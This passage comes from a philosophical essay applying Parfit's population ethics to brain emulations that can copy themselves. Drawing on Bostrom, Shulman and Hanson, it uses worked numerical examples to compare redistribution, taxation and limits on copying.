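In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose tentative principles for a world that humans share with digital minds. They think sufficiently accurate brain emulations would be conscious, and that two beings with the same functions and experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. If so, an emulation would matter as much as a human with the same mind.

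They propose that nobody should use a digital mind for work without its informed consent, if it can give consent. But they don't think consent is enough, because if employers want compliant workers, one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an "enormous exploited underclass". Hanson expects something close to this, since he thinks investors would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values".

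Bostrom and Shulman therefore add that creators should design and treat minds so that they are likely to approve of having been created. That test can't be the only one, because Kavka's slave child would pass it. They also say we should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve. Firms may lack the sympathy that parents have for children, so the law would have to prevent firms from making minds whose lives wouldn't be good enough. Labor laws and something like child protection services might need to extend to minds running on privately owned computers.

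Equal moral status doesn't require identical rules. Shulman and Bostrom argued in 2020 that if humans could have a baby every few minutes, societies would restrict reproduction, so similar limits on reproduction by digital minds need not be discriminatory. People who made copies might have to post a bond to cover the copies' needs, or share their own vote with them. Shulman and Bostrom also defended human property rights as a practical compromise, noting that we already protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. They were less sure that it would be acceptable to engineer digital minds to agree to it.

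Their later proposals suggest that existing humanity might control a significant fraction of all wealth, such as 10%. In the worked example, if each group divided its wealth equally, each human would own about eleven times as much as each em. That is still very unequal, but ems would own most of the economy.

### Institutions that would bring the case closer to mere addition

The most useful reforms would change who owes the debt. If whoever decides to make a copy has to post a bond or repay the loan, the copy doesn't start life in debt for its hardware. If ems do borrow, they should own their hardware once they have repaid a fair price for it, instead of paying rent for as long as they run. A guaranteed slow retirement would let them turn down work without dying. Giving ems legal standing, property rights and some political power would make it harder for humans to become a closed ruling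 class.

These protections would probably make ems more expensive to create, so there would be fewer of them and investors would earn less. Humans might then gain fewer than ten points each. They could even agree to take only enough from the em economy to replace their lost wages, and stay at 80. That would satisfy Parfit's second condition, because the ems' existence would leave humans neither better nor worse off. But people who see no value in extra lives would then have no reason to prefer the mixed world.

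Even then, Parfit's third condition might not hold, because humans at 80 could still give something to ems at 5, whereas in A+ the better-off group can't help the worse-off group. For the remaining inequality to count as innocent as Parfit's, we would have to show that further sharing wouldn't benefit ems, perhaps because they would spend whatever they received on making more copies.

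## What redistribution does when copying is unlimited

In Parfit's puzzle, few people object to the step from A+ to B, which shares welfare more equally among a fixed number of people. But if ems can copy themselves freely, sharing the humans' wealth with them doesn't lead to anything like B, because the ems spend it on more copies until each is back at subsistence.

### A transfer with fixed output

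Suppose the world's income is fixed at 2 trillion units a year, with half going to ten billion humans and half to one trillion ems. Each human then gets 100 units and each em gets 1, which just covers its running costs. A government then transfers four-fifths of the humans' income to the ems.

| | Income per human | Number of ems | Income per em |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 100 | 1 trillion | 1 |
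| After it, with a limit on copying | 20 | 1 trillion | 1.8 |
| After it, with free copying | 20 | 1.8 trillion | 1 |

If copying is limited, the transfer raises every em's income by 80%, much as Parfit's step requires. If copying is unlimited, the transfer instead increases the number of ems, to as many as 1.8 trillion at the old income. There would be fewer if ems spent some of the transfer on anything other than copies. The ems' trillion units of wages are now split among 1.8 trillion workers, so the average wage falls to about 0.56 and the transfer makes up the other 0.44. If the extra ems also produced something, their output would pay for still more copies, but each em's income would end up the same.

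Ems might still benefit for a while. If factories took a month to build hardware for the extra 800 billion, an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience that month as more than 80 years. But ems who wanted copies would bid up hardware prices in the meantime, and some of the transfer would go directly back to the humans who own the hardware.

Once copying has caught up, no em is better off than before and every human is poorer. The only gain is 800 billion extra lives, so anyone who sees no value in extra lives must think the transfer made things worse. Parfit's step from A+ to B was supposed to persuade those people too, because it adds nobody. His comparison of the two outcomes still holds, and a world where every human and em lives at level 6 may well be better than the mixed world, but transferring money wouldn't bring it about.

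If the government also transferred the humans' remaining income, there would be two trillion ems at subsistence and no rich humans. If em lives at subsistence are barely worth living, this outcome would be close to Z. So a society could reach something like Z by trying to help the poor, even if everyone in it rejected Parfit's argument.

Even totalists might prefer to limit copying. At a welfare level of 5, the extra 800 billion ems add 4,000 billion units of welfare. Raising the original trillion ems from 5 to 9 would add the same amount, and an 80% pay rise might well lift them above 9. An em with an income of 1 unit spends nearly all of it on staying switched on, so it could spend almost all of the additional 0.8 on other things.

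### Who pays for the copies

One participant in the reading group behind *Superintelligence 17* noticed a tension between the popular opinions that those with no capital should receive some and that the Repugnant Conclusion is bad. The participant said that if we keep redistributing away from groups that restrict their fertility, we ensure that conclusion.

Suppose two clans each earn 1,000 units a year. One has 100 members, who live on 10 units each, and the other has 1,000 members, who live at subsistence on 1 unit each. If the government keeps equalizing income per head, the larger clan can keep copying until the two clans together have 2,000 members. Everyone then lives on 1 unit, including the 100 members of the clan that made no copies.

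In his 1994 article, Hanson argued that uploads who "go wild in copying", just because they like having many copies, would become more numerous at first but end up with a smaller share of total wealth and eventually of the population. A grant for every copy would weaken that check, because other people would pay for the copies.

Bostrom's remedy is for parents to provide for their offspring from their own wealth. When someone in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion suggested making each lineage pay for its own copies, another participant answered that a simple market economy already works that way. This rule protects the savings of ems who don't copy, but it doesn't keep wages up. A copy that can earn its running costs needs nothing from its parent except perhaps a loan, so a trillion poor workers can still exist beside a few thrifty, rich ems.

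Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest a stricter rule, under which anyone who wants to create a mind would first have to set aside enough to guarantee it an adequate life without further transfers. In our example, if an adequate life cost 4 units a year, the ems' original half of world income could support only 250 billion of them. In a growing economy, the state could also allow some "free" offspring, as long as the population grew no faster.

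Bostrom and colleagues think a welfare system for digital minds would collapse without some such rule. Rich countries let people have as many children as they can and support any whose parents don't, which works because children take years to produce. They also calculate that 5% of world output would give every human $40,000 a year once the economy was 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. But if a trillion ems qualified for the same payment, the bill would be more than six times that larger economy's output.

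An equal payment would therefore have to be much smaller, and Shulman and Bostrom expect it to fall below what a human needs to survive. Giving money where it does the most good wouldn't help the humans either, since the money needed to keep a human alive for one more day might support a digital mind for a year.

Copying could also affect who decides on transfers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that one vote per AI instance would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. They could then vote themselves larger grants and use the money to make more voters. Bostrom and colleagues note that making digital beings share their votes with their copies would remove the incentive to copy for political power, because the group's total voting power would stay the same.

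A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion proposed treating income the same way. Each "citizen unit", whether one person or a billion copies, would get a fixed number of votes and a fixed basic income, so a unit that made more copies would have less for each. Another participant replied that most ems would then live in the crowded units, so the typical em would still be poor. Copies who grew apart from their unit might also want to leave and claim their own share. The proposal would therefore need a quota on departures, which is another limit on population growth.

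### Taxing ems

Hanson concedes that his proposed tax on ems would move money from the poor to the relatively rich if we count each copy separately. If we count by clan, the tax takes from the rich. In our example, if a thousand clans share the ems' trillion units, each clan receives a billion, which is ten million times as much as one human receives.

Under free copying, a lasting tax on ems would reduce their number but not what each has to live on. An em already at subsistence can't pay the tax and keep running for long, so the population would shrink until wages rose enough to cover it. If the tax took a fifth of the ems' half of total income, each human's income would rise from 100 to 120 units, and there would be 800 billion ems instead of a trillion, each still living on 1 unit. Because most ems are temporary copies, the population could shrink without evicting anyone if ems made fewer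 new copies.

The tax reduces total em welfare by 1,000 billion units at level 5, and each human would have to gain 100 points to offset this. A totalist should therefore dislike the tax, unless it is the only politically acceptable alternative to a ban. On the view that extra lives add nothing, the tax is good because the humans gain and the remaining ems are no worse off. Hanson expects total wealth to grow more slowly with the tax than without it, but still faster than in a world without uploads. He also warns that especially heavy taxes on uploads could make it harder to keep the peace.

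Redistribution among ems can also favor the successful. In *Em Redistribution*, Hanson says one clan can be better off than another because its members have higher average incomes or because the clan as a whole has more members and resources. Governments have usually considered only average incomes, and almost never take from families with many descendants to give to families with few.

He expects many humans, perhaps most, to pay for a few ems and leave them well provided for. A small number of very employable humans will produce huge clans, most of whose members earn close to subsistence. Suppose one person creates three ems with 10 units each, while a contract lawyer has a billion copies with 1 unit each. Redistribution based on individual income would move money from the three to the billion. This helps the poorer individuals, but the money goes to the descendants of the more successful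 human. If the lawyer's clan spends it on more copies, its members end up no richer.

Hanson thinks that such a redistribution system would mostly move money from humans to ems if it included both, since typical ems are poorer in purely financial terms than the poorest humans. If the system adjusted for ems' lower living costs, it might encourage or even require poor humans to become ems, because ems cost less to support.

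### Fewer and richer ems

A society that could limit copying would have a third option besides the mixed world and the human-only world. Suppose it allowed only 100 billion ems, a tenth as many as in the mixed world. Because their labor would be scarcer, they would earn more and could live at level 40. Humans would collect less from them and live at 85 instead of 90. These figures are assumed, like those for the other two worlds.

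| What we compare | Human-only world | Mixed world, free copying | Mixed world, limited copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare (billions) | 800 | 5,900 | 4,850 |
| Average welfare | 80 | 5.84 | 44 |
| Gap between best and worst off | 0 | 85 | 45 |
| Sum of square roots, a priority view (billions) | 89 | 2,331 | 725 |
| Level of the worst off | 80 | 5 | 40 |
| Total above a critical level of 10 (billions) | 700 | −4,200 | 3,750 |
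| Humans' welfare only | 80 | 90 | 85 |

Limited copying comes first on only one of these rows, but it never comes last. (The gap measures inequality, so smaller is better; on the other rows, higher is better.) It would also come first on the total view if the ems lived above level 50.5. The priority view sets a much higher threshold because it gives so much weight to lives at level 5. With square roots, the 100 billion ems would have to live above level 500 for limited copying to beat free copying.

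Critical-level views favor the limit most strongly. The limit gives the best of the three worlds at any critical level between about 1.2 and 40.5, which covers most levels that anyone is likely to defend. How these views ranked the original two worlds depended on whether a life at level 5 was good enough to be worth adding, whereas a life at level 40 is much more clearly worth adding.

Egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself, whom Parfit (1997) calls Telic Egalitarians, will prefer limited copying to free copying if they care about the size of the gap between rich and poor, though the human-only world is still the most equal. Another measure of inequality is the average gap between two people picked at random, which is about 7 points with limited copying and only 1.7 with free copying, because free copying leaves nearly everyone equally poor. An egalitarian who uses this measure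 would have to prefer more poor ems to fewer well-off ones, which seems to me a good reason not to use it.

Adding a third world can also change how the other two compare. Under Meacham's rule of choosing the outcome with the least harm, the mixed world contained no harm when the only alternative was the human-only world. But suppose the 100 billion ems allowed under limited copying would also exist under free copying. Each of them could have lived at 40 instead of 5, so the mixed world with free copying contains 3,500 billion units of harm, compared with 100 billion in the human-only world and 50 billion under limited copying. Free copying is therefore acceptable under this rule if the only alternative is no ems, but it is the worst of the three when limited copying could give ems better lives.

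The charge of injustice also becomes stronger if society can limit copying, because transfers then do help, and humans can't excuse themselves by saying that ems would only spend the money on more copies.

### What enforcement would need

A limit on copying would fail even if most ems obeyed it. If 99% of ems stopped copying and the other 1% doubled their numbers every month, that 1% would be a majority within seven months. One participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion thought that strict enforcement would most likely require a singleton, a single agent or authority that controls the whole world. Another remarked that people must also coordinate to achieve what their shared ethical principles recommend, which is much harder than sharing them.

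Ems themselves could try to limit copying. In an excerpt on Econlib, Hanson says his wage forecast assumes they have not organized to avoid competing with each other. His 1994 article allows that some families of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make, to keep their prices up. This might work for a family with a rare skill. Otherwise, the limit would have to cover every family able to learn the job, since any family left out could undercut the rest.

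Bostrom and colleagues warn that a country that protects digital workers could lose business to countries that don't, and say that avoiding the subsistence wages Hanson predicts would take global coordination. Hanson adds that even a world government might miss copying that people hide with cryptography. In his summary of *The Age of Em*, he accepts that strong global coordination could keep wages from falling so far, but says it would need strong surveillance, "which is hard to manage".

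Bostrom and Shulman describe what that surveillance might involve. Society would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house a digital mind, including privately owned computers. To protect privacy, a digital inspector could search a computer, report only whether it found a crime, and then erase its memory of the search. Rival states could rely on "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement, though each side would have to check that the other hadn't hidden a flaw in them. The law might also give less political power to minds created by illegal mass copying, so that nobody gained votes by breaking the limit.

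That last measure punishes copies for how someone else created them. Deleting illegal copies would be worse, since they would be people who might want to keep living. Penalties on whoever made or financed the copies seem fairer, but might not deter someone who cared more about having many descendants than about money.

This much control over computers would be dangerous if misused, a drawback of the third option that the table leaves out. If limiting copying required a permanent world dictatorship, some people who rank limited copying first would reasonably prefer one of the other worlds.

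### Abundance for those who exist

Hanson objects to limiting population growth. When a participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion argued that automation could deliver universal abundance, Hanson replied that this would require strong limits, which would mean abundance for people who already exist and "the worse poverty possible for the not-yet-existing".

It is odd to call this poverty, since an em that nobody creates doesn't go without anything. On a person-affecting view, then, Hanson's objection has no force. A totalist can object instead that the limit prevents 900 billion lives worth living, but on the total view this counts against the limit only if those lives would contain more welfare than the limit adds for everyone else. In our figures they would, by 1,050 billion units, but they would not if each remaining em gained slightly more than 10 extra points.

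Unlimited copying also prevents some possible people from existing. It creates only the ems who can pay their way, and a totalist might prefer to subsidize others who would be happier but less productive. So letting the market determine who exists also needs a defense, and the fact that a limit on copying would prevent some people from existing isn't enough to show that the market's result is better.

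In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson gives a different reason to oppose limits on reproduction. He thinks today's dominant culture is drifting into habits that don't sustain it, and he expects world population to start falling within a few decades, followed by a long pause in innovation. Competition among fast-growing populations of digital minds would select for cultures that can sustain themselves. He accuses people who want strong limits of accepting this drift "no matter the cost" and of trusting governments too readily to handle it.

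If he is right about the decline, the human-only world may be worse in the long run than our example assumes. But a culture that spreads well isn't necessarily good for the people in it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution may favor whatever reproduces best in the very short run over the values of existing governments and voters. According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom also worries that artificial minds may eventually lose consciousness if having experiences isn't the most effective way to earn a wage. Their economy could then keep growing without benefiting anyone in it.
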